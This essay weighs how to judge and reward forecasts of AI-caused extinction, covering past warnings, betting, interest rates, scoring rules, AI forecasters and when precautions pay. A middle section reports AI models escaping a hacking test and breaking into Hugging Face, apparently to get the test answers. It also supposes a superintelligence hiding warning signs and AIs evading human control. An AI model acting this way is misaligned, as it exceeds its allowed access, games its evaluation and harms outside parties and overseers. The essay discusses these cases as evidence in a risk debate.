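Thomas's argument seems sound, so the ratios of 1.25 to 1 and 10 to 1 stand, and people can also learn from humanity's long survival. Thomas discusses an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, based on the 200,000 years our species has existed. That record supports a natural extinction risk of one in 100 million per year a million times more strongly than a risk of 7 in 100,000. This is a good reason to think that asteroids and volcanoes won't kill everyone this century. It gives no such reassurance about AI, which has existed for only a tiny part of that time.

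### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In the 1990s engineers warned that many computer programs stored years as two digits and would treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and New Year's Day 2000 brought only scattered failures. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had never been serious. Countries that spent much less also had few problems, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. But many of them relied less on old software, and they benefited from repairs suppliers made for all their customers.

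Survival after precautions is weaker evidence against a warning than survival without them. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 50% chance if nobody acts and a 5% chance if people take precautions, while a sceptic says 1% either way. If nobody acts and no disaster follows, the odds that the sceptic is right rather than the forecaster roughly double (99/50). If people take precautions and no disaster follows, those odds rise by only about 4% (99/95).

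"You were only safe because you listened to me" can therefore be a fair reply, but it can also excuse any failed warning. The ozone layer shows how to tell the difference. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase these chemicals out, and the worst damage never happened. Scientists don't count this as a failed prediction, because they had evidence of the danger apart from the disaster. They had measured a hole in the layer over Antarctica, traced it to chlorine from these chemicals, and later saw signs of recovery as the chlorine declined. The engineers of the 1990s could also test their warning, by setting an unrepaired computer's clock forward.

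Anyone who credits precautions with preventing an AI catastrophe should have evidence of this kind. It also helps if they said beforehand which precautions would matter, and how much. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support the development of tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes two reactions from people concerned about AI risk. Daniel Kokotajlo became more hopeful, which Alexander translates into a single-digit percentage-point increase in humanity's chance of survival. Nate Soares, in Alexander's paraphrase, called the letter too little, too late. If people do nothing more and no catastrophe comes, Kokotajlo can credit the letter with a few percentage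 points of the chance of survival, while Soares can credit it with very little.

### The Hugging Face breach

Since nobody could record human extinction, both sides look for evidence in smaller events that are more likely if one side is right than if the other is. The most discussed so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Scientific American reported that the damage disclosed at first was limited.

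Alexander gives the concerned side's reading in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He grants that it was a hacking test, that OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards, and that it may have set up the test environment badly. But he considers the breach a textbook example of an AI trying to succeed at its task in ways its makers did not intend. He answers the objection that the AI was only doing what OpenAI told it to do by saying that the concerned side always expected misalignment to work this way. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was normal but that people would come to see the incident as "an inflection point in AI safety".

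In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, the sceptical writer Cal Newport blames a careless company rather than a rogue agent. He points out that OpenAI had combined a model with tools for breaking into systems, and that the model then broke into one. He cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received warnings about this kind of accident and that its staff were unsurprised. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, blames self-serving hype for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) notes that a company which admits its model hacked another firm is also boasting a little about the model.

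Gary Marcus takes a position between these views in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026). He agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that the agents did unexpectedly bad things, but that Patel's talk of "secret AI civilizations" misleads people about what happened.

Alexander and Newport both say the breach wasn't surprising, though they disagree about almost everything else. If Alexander would have given such an incident an 80% chance and Newport 60%, the breach favours Alexander's view by only 1.3 to 1. It is stronger evidence against the view that language models merely imitate text and so would never pursue a goal in harmful ways. If someone had given such an incident a 5% chance for that reason, the breach would favour Alexander's view over theirs by 16 to 1. But it mainly supports the second step in the case for concern, that an AI's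 aims can diverge from ours. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could overpower society.

People on both sides can read too much into a mild first case. Alexander disputes an argument he attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen, that the danger must be mild because the first case was. He points out that the first cloud of a hurricane may bring only light rain. That is a fair reply, but people know that hurricanes get worse towards the centre because they have been through many. With AI, the steady growth in capabilities is a reason to expect worse incidents, though defenders will have better tools as well.

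On the concerned side, Buck Shlegeris warned his allies not to claim that the breach shows alignment training is useless. He suspects that OpenAI had given some of the models no such training. Alexander takes the warning seriously but notes that OpenAI has confirmed only that it removed the safeguards against hacking.

Anyone who counts the breach as evidence of danger must also count a year without one as at least slight evidence of safety, and people who are reassured by quiet years should be worried by the breach. Alexander suggests that a true superintelligence would try to avoid giving any warning. If so, a lack of warnings would be little evidence about such a system, and those who believe this need to say what else would reassure them.

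The breach may also change what later survival shows. Sam Altman said OpenAI paused training afterwards, and safety researchers told Fortune that the attack might prompt regulation. If strict rules follow and no catastrophe comes, people could argue about whether the rules prevented one, as they argued in January 2000 about whether repairs had prevented Y2K failures.

### Saying in advance what would count as an error

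Forecasters could avoid many of these arguments by writing down beforehand what would show that they were wrong. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, describes one such test for Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which AI systems come to earn a larger share of the world's income than human workers do and some people are still alive 24 months later. Traders bet on whether he would then clearly and publicly admit that his forecasts of doom were wrong. In late 2025 they put the chance at 46%.

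An automated economy with people still living in it would count against the view that extinction will come soon after machines surpass us. But the question requires AI only about as general as GPT-3, a model from 2020, so Yudkowsky could reply that nobody had yet built the kind of AI he warned about. Two years might also be too short a test if the AI were waiting until it was sure of winning.

A better test would specify a capability, such as outperforming the best human scientists in every field, and how many years of survival after an AI reaches it would count against the forecast. If humanity survived that period, the evidence would favour a sceptic who had given survival a 99% chance over someone who had given it 5% by about 20 to 1. Against Christiano's 30% chance of a takeover, the ratio would again be only about 1.4 to 1. Survival would therefore count most against the most confident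 forecasts of catastrophe, but the test can't start until someone has built such a system.

The prediction a sceptic should write down depends on why they are sceptical. Someone who expects progress to stall could name an achievement that AI will not reach by 2030. Someone who trusts that people can switch an AI off could agree to admit they were wrong if one kept running for weeks while its owners tried to stop it. Samuel Hammond, whom Astral Codex Ten cites, distinguishes between an AI that misbehaves, as in July, and one that has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control. The second kind would clearly contradict the view that human oversight will hold. If a sceptic would accept only extinction as proof, nothing a living person could observe would count against their view.

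Both sides can also forecast disasters that would leave many people alive to check the result. For example, experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. If none occurs, the result will favor a forecast of 1% over theirs by about 1.3 to 1. If one does, it will favor theirs by more than 20 to 1.

Smaller disasters, however, do less to show which side is right. Superforecasters already expect AI to cause a serious accident by 2050, so one would not contradict their forecast. The events that would best distinguish the two views are those that the fewest people would survive. The Manifold question resolves to "N/A" if everyone dies within the 24 months.

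## How can forecasters be rewarded for an answer nobody may live to check?

A forecaster can lose points for wrongly predicting that AI will kill everyone but can never win any for predicting it correctly, so even sincere pessimists have a reason to report a lower probability than they believe.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a catastrophe has probability *p* and reports *r*. If organisers can grade both outcomes, the Brier penalty is (1 − *r*)² when the catastrophe happens and *r*² when it doesn't. The forecaster expects a penalty of

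*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

The slope of this expression is 2(*r* − *p*), which is zero at *r* = *p*, so an honest report gives the lowest expected penalty. Economists call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. But if the catastrophe kills everyone, nobody is left to apply the first penalty, and the forecaster expects only

(1 − *p*)*r*²

This is smallest at *r* = 0, whatever the forecaster believes. The table shows the expected penalties for someone who thinks the risk is 20%.

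| Report | Penalty if both outcomes count | Penalty if only survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.032 |
| 5% | 0.183 | 0.002 |
| 0% | 0.200 | 0 |

Changing the payment formula wouldn't help. Suppose organisers pay *f*(*r*) for a report of *r* if humanity survives. A forecaster who puts the probability of extinction at *p* expects to receive (1 − *p*) × *f*(*r*), and the report that maximises this is the same whether *p* is 0.1% or 90%. To reward honesty, organisers have to pay before the catastrophe or grade forecasts against something other than the outcome.

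Prediction markets have the same problem. Nobody could collect on a contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2100, so it should cost almost nothing even if every trader expects to die. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives, should cost about as much as a safe bond, because both pay whenever anyone is alive to spend the money. A trader might still buy the extinction contract at 3 cents, hoping to sell it at 6 cents after alarming news, but that is a bet on what other traders will pay, so the market price doesn't measure the probability of extinction.

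### Paying the pessimist first

In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet in which the optimist paid in advance, so that the pessimist could spend the money before any catastrophe. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then.

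Ignoring interest, the pessimist breaks even when the $100 received equals the average repayment:

100 = 200 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 50%

But $100 invested for 13 years at 2% above inflation grows to 100 × 1.02¹³, or about $129. The break-even point is then lower:

129 = 200 × (1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 35%

Invested at a real interest rate of 5.5%, the $100 would double, so even someone certain of survival could take Yudkowsky's side without losing money. Caplan therefore sees the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

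The bet shows at most that Yudkowsky's credence is above 35% and Caplan's is below it, which was already clear. A series of bets with different repayments could in principle measure someone's credence more precisely. At 2% interest, a person who puts the risk at 10% should be willing to repay up to $144 for the $100, and a person who puts it at 0.1% up to $129. These are equivalent to 13-year loans at 2.8% and 2.0%. Ordinary differences in people's need for cash would easily hide a gap that small, so such bets can identify people who are nearly certain of doom but can't distinguish most concerned people from sceptics.

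Nobody else took up Caplan's offer until 2026, when Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, accepted $250 in return for repaying an inflation-adjusted $500 at the start of 2030. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, points out that he will double his money in under four years this time. With so little time for interest to build up, at a 2% rate the pessimist breaks even if the chance of the world ending before repayment is about 46%.

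Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024. Vasco Grilo writes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn agreed to pay €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are still alive. Grilo expected his investments to earn 5% a year above inflation, which would have turned the €10,000 into about €12,000. To match that, he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised sum on average, and he expected to receive 90%.

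Grilo guessed that the risk of extinction was one in ten million per year, or about one in 2.7 million over the life of the bet. He allowed 10% for not getting the full benefit, which is about 270,000 times larger. His main concern was whether Colbourn would pay, so he could have accepted the same terms even if he had thought extinction a thousand times more likely.

Default is a serious problem for these bets. A pessimist who expects to die has little reason to keep money for the repayment, as one reader told Colbourn. Setting the money aside as security would reassure the optimist, but then the pessimist couldn't spend it before the predicted catastrophe and would gain almost nothing. Several people offered Colbourn further bets, and one required him to secure the bet against an asset such as a building. He had heard that a court wouldn't enforce such a contract.

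Another reader, Zach Stein-Perlman, argued that Colbourn could have done better by borrowing €10,000 and repaying about €15,000 four years later. Under either arrangement, he would owe nothing if the world ended. Colbourn replied that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan, and that he mainly wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the risk. He also thought PauseAI could do more than twice as much good with the money in 2024 as in 2028. These reasons are sensible, but they make it harder to infer from the terms how likely he thought catastrophe was.

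Even someone who expects AI to go well might take the pessimist's side of the bet. If AI makes people so rich that a dollar in 2030 is worth half as much to them as a dollar now, the $200 they repay is worth no more to them than the $100 they received, and the break-even credence in catastrophe is zero. Colbourn hoped to more than double his capital if the world survived.

### What savers expect

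The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking for people's beliefs in *real interest rates*, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and if enough of them act on this, rates rise. A standard approximation is

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth in consumption + yearly chance of extinction

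where γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year. If every saver agreed with Hubinger, real rates would be about one percentage point higher than if nobody expected extinction.

The middle term makes a high rate ambiguous. If γ is 1 and savers expect AI to raise growth by three percentage points, rates rise by three points even if nobody expects to die. Low long-term rates are more informative because they suggest that savers expect neither a catastrophe nor a boom soon, which is what Chow and his colleagues concluded from the rates they saw.

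That inference holds only if savers have thought about the question, and trading does little to correct them if they haven't. An investor who foresees extinction and bets on rising rates benefits only if others come to agree while there is still time to spend the profit. The method also can't detect small or distant risks. The sceptics' 0.12% risk by 2100 would raise rates by less than two thousandths of a percentage point, and the concerned group's 20%, spread evenly over the century, would raise them by about 0.3 points. Ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide either effect.

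Caplan applies the same reasoning to individuals. He says he has never met a "doomer" who said they were borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95%. But for someone who puts it at 10% over ten years, the chance of not living to repay only lowers the effective interest rate on a loan from 5% to 3.9% above inflation. A discount of about one point is a weak reason to go deeply into debt, especially for anyone who wants to spend the decade trying to prevent the catastrophe.

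### Paying people to predict each other

Organisers can also grade a forecast against other people's forecasts, which are available immediately. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two independent teams, and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median. If you know the other team is skilled and trying to find the truth, the best way to predict their answer should be to look for the truth yourself.

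But people can also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each wins a prize if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these is an *equilibrium*, meaning nobody can gain by changing their answer if the other two keep theirs.

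But suppose that everyone knows one of the three always works hard, that the prize is worth the effort, and that all three expect hard work to lead everyone to the same answer. Then the only equilibrium is for all three to work hard and give the careful answer, because any other answer wouldn't match the hard worker's.

Forecasters can still have reasons to hide what they believe. If you think the other team is too optimistic, you score better by reporting its optimistic forecast than your own. If you have read a relevant article in a language few people know, using it helps your score only if the other team finds it too. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

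Karger and colleagues tested the idea on questions with known answers. People rewarded for predicting other forecasters were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcome, and both groups beat a control group with no reward for accuracy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that the researchers told participants to predict a separate panel of superforecasters. The experiment therefore shows that people try hard when their target is a trusted panel, but it didn't test two teams predicting each other. In a second study, superforecasters did predict each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect Covid deaths. Their answers converged, and the researchers think the resulting ranking of policies looks sound in hindsight.

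The assumption that hard work leads everyone to the same answer is false for AI catastrophe, since the adversarial collaboration produced answers of 20% and 0.12% after eight weeks of work. Suppose each team has 60 sceptics at 0.12% and 40 concerned members at 20%. Each team's median is 0.12%, so the concerned members earn most by reporting 0.12%. If the proportions were reversed, the sceptics would earn most by reporting 20%. Either way, the organisers would see near-unanimous forecasts, and the number would depend on whom they had recruited.

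*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range risks. The 2022 tournament asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports how skill at these predictions related to estimates of the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100.

| Skill at predicting others | Superforecasters | Experts |
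|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Worst fifth | 7% | 32% |

*The Returns to Science* suggests that people who predict others well probably understand their opponents' arguments best, which would count in the sceptics' favour. A more mundane explanation is that most people assume others think roughly as they do. Someone who assumes this and whose own estimate is 32% will predict a group with a low median badly, while someone at 1% will do well without understanding the other side's arguments. The tournament's resolved questions also count against the paper's suggestion. If predicting people well were a sign of good judgement about the future, we would expect participants who were better at predicting events to be less worried about the long-run risks too, but they were not noticeably so.

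### Markets that settle themselves

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a market meant to score forecasters against a forecast that is better informed than their own.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds any private information, and states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If this is 2%, an average market collects 50 forecasts.
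3. The organiser treats the last forecast as the answer and pays earlier forecasters for how much closer to it they moved the market.
4. The last few forecasters, perhaps ten, get a flat fee, because too few people come after them to judge their work.

If the previous forecast was *a*, yours is *b* and the final one is *z*, you receive

*z* × ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *z*) × ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*))

Suppose you raise the market from 2% to 5%. If it closes at 6%, you earn about 0.026 units, and if it closes at 1%, you lose about 0.022. If you repeat 2%, you get nothing either way.

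Scoring forecasters against the final forecast can reward honesty. If you report your true credence and later forecasters believe you, your best guess of the final forecast is your own figure, since you can't expect new evidence to move it in a particular direction. You still have an incentive to exaggerate, because the formula gives a higher reward for confident agreement than for hesitant agreement. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears once enough later forecasters contribute independent evidence, which outweighs your exaggeration.

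The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same prior, reasons by Bayes' rule and cares only about the average payment, and that everyone knows this. Each person's evidence must also be independent of the others' once the truth is fixed, and neither negligible nor overwhelming. Under these conditions, truth-telling is an equilibrium, but not the only one. In others, everyone repeats the first forecast and earns nothing, or everyone swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no".

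These are almost the conditions under which Aumann's theorem rules out the disagreement. But the two sides of the AI dispute have different priors, and much of their evidence comes from the same few arguments. A concerned forecaster who expects most later forecasters to be sceptics would again earn more by moving their forecast towards the sceptics' view. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments to test how well the market works.

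*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, also warns of manipulation. If 10 of 100 traders want to push the result in one direction, there is a 10% chance that one of them makes the final forecast, which determines everyone's pay. The post also argues that the market would be biased against scenarios in which AI destroys humanity before anyone learns more about the danger. Closing the market within a week avoids most of the risk that traders die before they are paid, but the last trader will know little more than the first. The last trader may know a great deal if the market runs for ten years, but traders must survive that long to be paid. The post still argues that good incentives for some scenarios are better than none, which seems right if most routes to catastrophe would give years of warning.

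### Letting a later panel decide

LEAP used a simpler form of the same idea when it asked panellists how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". The Forecasting Research Institute first misreported these figures as probabilities, then corrected the wording after readers objected.

Nobody can recover your probability of rapid progress from your forecast of how many panel members will say it happened. Suppose you see a 30% chance of rapid progress, and expect 80% of the panel to say it happened if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The average share is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 5, or 27.5%. You should forecast 27.5% if the organisers penalise the square of the error, but 5% if they penalise the error itself. Someone certain that progress will be moderate and that the panel will disagree about it might also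 forecast 27.5%.

A panel could also judge in hindsight which estimate had been reasonable. Manifold's play-money question *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* is to be settled by a poll of philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and, if any exist, superintelligences. They will say what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. The market stood at 38%. Unlike a Brier score, this method doesn't automatically penalize pessimists if humanity survives, because the panel could decide that 30% had been right and that people were lucky.

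One reader of the question expects enormous hindsight bias, though another replied that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without it. The first reader also noticed that a poll can take place only in worlds where the catastrophe didn't happen, which would distort the result even if the panel's judgement were perfect. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 50% risk of extinction, or completely safe. The right estimate today is 25%. But half of the dangerous worlds will have no panel, so only a third of the worlds with a panel were dangerous. A forecaster paid for predicting the panel's verdict should therefore expect an average of about 17% and report that.

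Organisers could correct this by dividing the stakes by the panel's estimate of the chance that humanity would survive. If the panel judged that the risk had been 50%, they would double the stakes, to make up for the half of such worlds where nobody survives to serve on a panel. The correction depends on the panel's estimate being right, and few forecasters alive today would care much about a payment in 2100.

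### Asking about something that will be settled

Organisers can instead ask about earlier events that people will live to see. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to develop *conditional trees*, which branch from early questions to the final one. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that AI systems will evade human control in some specified way by 2030, a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do, and a 10% chance if they don't. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%. In 2030 the organisers can score the 30%, but not the 40% or the 10%. The adversarial collaboration suggests that most of the disagreement is about conditional probabilities like these two.

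Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as advice. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a frightening AI incident, which would make strict safety laws much more likely. Suppose also that the laws halve the risk of catastrophe whether or not the incident happens.

| | Chance | Chance that laws pass | Risk without laws | Risk with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 20% | 80% | 30% | 15% |
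| No incident | 80% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

A good forecaster would then put the chance of catastrophe at about 11% if the laws pass and 6% if they don't. The first figure is higher because the laws pass mostly in worlds that were already dangerous, but a minister who saw only the two figures might conclude that the laws themselves are dangerous. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what would happen if the government adopted a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Nobody can ever observe the answer, so they wanted a scoring method that doesn't need it.

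### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could answer thousands of such questions cheaply, and they are now about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

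The human forecasts in this comparison are old. According to *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, they come from 39 superforecasters who spent nine days on the questions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, and its description is a little unfair, since the participants could see and discuss each other's forecasts for roughly the second half of the nine days. A newer comparison also finds humans and AI close. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20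 points.

Good Judgment's complaint about copying matters more for questions about extinction. When the Institute gave GPT-4.5, an earlier model, the prediction-market price for each question, the model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Copying is a good strategy when the market is accurate, but the market price of extinction isn't a probability.

Training can't directly teach a system to estimate extinction risk either. Developers can improve a forecasting system using questions with known answers, but the answer to every past question about whether humanity would survive the month is yes. A system trained on many of these would learn to put the risk at zero, for the same reason that a person scored only on survival should report zero. The models' estimates on AIRO, the Institute's risk dashboard, therefore depend on skill learned elsewhere carrying over to a different kind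 of question.

Alexander lists three AI abilities that remained unproven in November 2026: making good conditional forecasts, telling what a policy would cause, and predicting AI progress. The specialists he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions but would improve gradually, and they hoped to have a better measure within a few months. To test causal forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. They can then check forecasts against a correct answer, which they can't do with real policies, though skill at the game may not transfer to governments.

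Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that when he asked two AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, they put its chances at 1% and 2.2%. People in his movement had just put a great deal of money and effort into such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at, but admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they conflicted with his worldview.

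## What follows if the concerned are right, and what if the sceptics are?

Nobody can yet show whether 20% or 0.12% is closer to the truth, but governments and companies still have to decide how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe and how much progress to give up for safety. People who disagree widely about a risk sometimes agree about what to do. One homeowner may put the chance of a fire this year at one in 300 and another at one in 3,000, and both may sensibly buy insurance. Whether such a disagreement should change the decision depends on the harm from ignoring a real danger and the losses from guarding against an imaginary one.

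### Four cases

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied both mistakes. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), he asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth and longer lives. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) and *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), the philosopher David Thorstad questions how much of the future such efforts could save.

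Strong precautions could mean a pause of several years, a ban on the largest training runs, or spending several percent of national income on safety.

| | People take strong precautions | People don't |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | They may prevent the catastrophe, but in Jones's main example no amount of spending removes more than half the risk. Some precautions may backfire, as Thorstad fears research on deflecting asteroids would. | Eight billion people may die, and nobody is born after them. Thorstad quotes an estimate that this would cost 10 million billion future lives. |
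| The danger isn't real | Cures and growth come late. If AI would halve death rates, as in one of Jones's scenarios, each year of delay costs about 40 million lives. A few governments or firms gain power, and present harms get less attention. | People get the benefits at once. In one of Jones's examples they become 55 times richer in 40 years. Smaller accidents still happen. |

The 40 million comes from Jones's assumption that AI could cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, since half a percent of eight billion people is 40 million. This is a generous estimate for the case against delay, because it assumes the cures would reach everyone as soon as the AI existed.

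In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said countries might control advanced AI as they control nuclear weapons, through international agreements and institutions (Gilson, 2026). Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Similar controls would leave advanced AI with a few governments and their suppliers, who could use it against rivals or their own citizens even if the AI worked as intended.

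The lower left cell also includes Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, as well as the loss of money that could have been spent on other causes. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, moving a billion dollars from bed nets to AI safety would mean 200,000 fewer lives saved.

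Precautions can also make the danger worse. A country that learns to push asteroids away from the Earth also learns to push them towards it, and Thorstad notes that even people who worry about extinction oppose research on the technology for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

### When a precaution pays

Suppose someone's credence in catastrophe is *p*, the catastrophe would cost *L*, and a precaution costs *C* and removes a share *f* of the risk. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the person pays *C* and still faces an expected loss of *p*(1 − *f*)*L*. The precaution pays if *C* is less than *pfL*, or

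*p* > *C* / (*f* × *L*)

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and removes 10% of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. It is worth taking if the risk is above 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. The concerned group estimates the risk at 20%, so they should take the precaution, which would save 20 units on average. The sceptics estimate it at 0.12%, so they should not, because it would save only 0.12 units on average. An onlooker who averages the two groups' estimates should also take the precaution, since both common ways of averaging put the risk above 1%.

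The answer changes with the size of the loss and with how well the precaution works.

| Loss, if the precaution costs 1 | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Who should take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% | Both groups |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% | Only the concerned |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% | Only the concerned |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | Only the concerned |
| 100 | 1% | 100% | Neither group |

The two groups should therefore disagree about a precaution only when the threshold lies between 0.12% and 20%. Precautions in that range would save between 5 and 833 times their cost if the catastrophe were certain to happen otherwise. Both groups should support a precaution that would save more than 833 times its cost, such as a cheap and effective test for dangerous abilities, and neither should support one that would save less than 5 times its cost.

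A one-year pause falls inside the range if we count only deaths among people now alive. On Jones's assumption about death rates, 40 million more people would die because of the pause, whereas extinction would kill 8 billion. If the pause removes 10% of the risk, it saves lives in expectation only if the risk of extinction is above 5%. Even if it removed all of the risk, the threshold would be 0.5%, which is still above the sceptics' estimates, so they should reject it. Counting years of life instead of deaths would strengthen the case for the pause, since most people who die each year are old, whereas extinction would kill children too. Counting future generations would strengthen it much more.

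One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both are much too high. This holds for any precaution with a threshold below 1%. But someone at 25% should be willing to give up 25 times as much for the same protection as someone at 1%, so the two would disagree about the pause with a 5% threshold. The remark also doesn't show that the two groups should want the same policies, because the median sceptic's estimate was only 0.12%.

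People can disagree about *f* as much as about *p*, and Jones gives a reason why *f* may be very small for a company acting alone. He describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they slowed down together. A company that stops may only be replaced by a less careful rival. The same slowdown could have a threshold of 1% as part of a treaty and over 100% as one company's policy, so a worried executive could consistently support the treaty and keep building.

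The chance that a restriction backfires also reduces *f*. Suppose a restriction has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of increasing it by a tenth. On average it removes only 2% of the risk, so a threshold of 1% rises to 5%. If the two chances are equal, the average is zero, and no credence in catastrophe is high enough to justify the restriction.

### How much risk is growth worth?

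In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones works out when people should stop using an AI that makes them 10% richer every year but might also kill them all. He starts from what Americans already pay for safety. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, roughly six times what an average person spends in a year. Another year with the AI is worthwhile as long as

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

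with the value of life measured in years of spending. If the risk is 2% a year, the left side is 2% × 6 = 12%, which is more than 10%, so people should never switch the AI on. If the risk is 1%, the left side is only 6%, and they should use it until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly spending.

How long that takes depends on γ, which again measures how fast extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, they should carry on for 40 years, by which time they will be 55 times richer and will have run a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

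Jones then considers a single gamble, in which extinction either happens as soon as people adopt the AI or never happens. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI makes everyone infinitely rich | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

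When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how much money can improve a person's life, so even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk. The benefit of longer life has no such limit in Jones's model. A lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both reduce a person's chance of dying, so people can trade one directly against the other.

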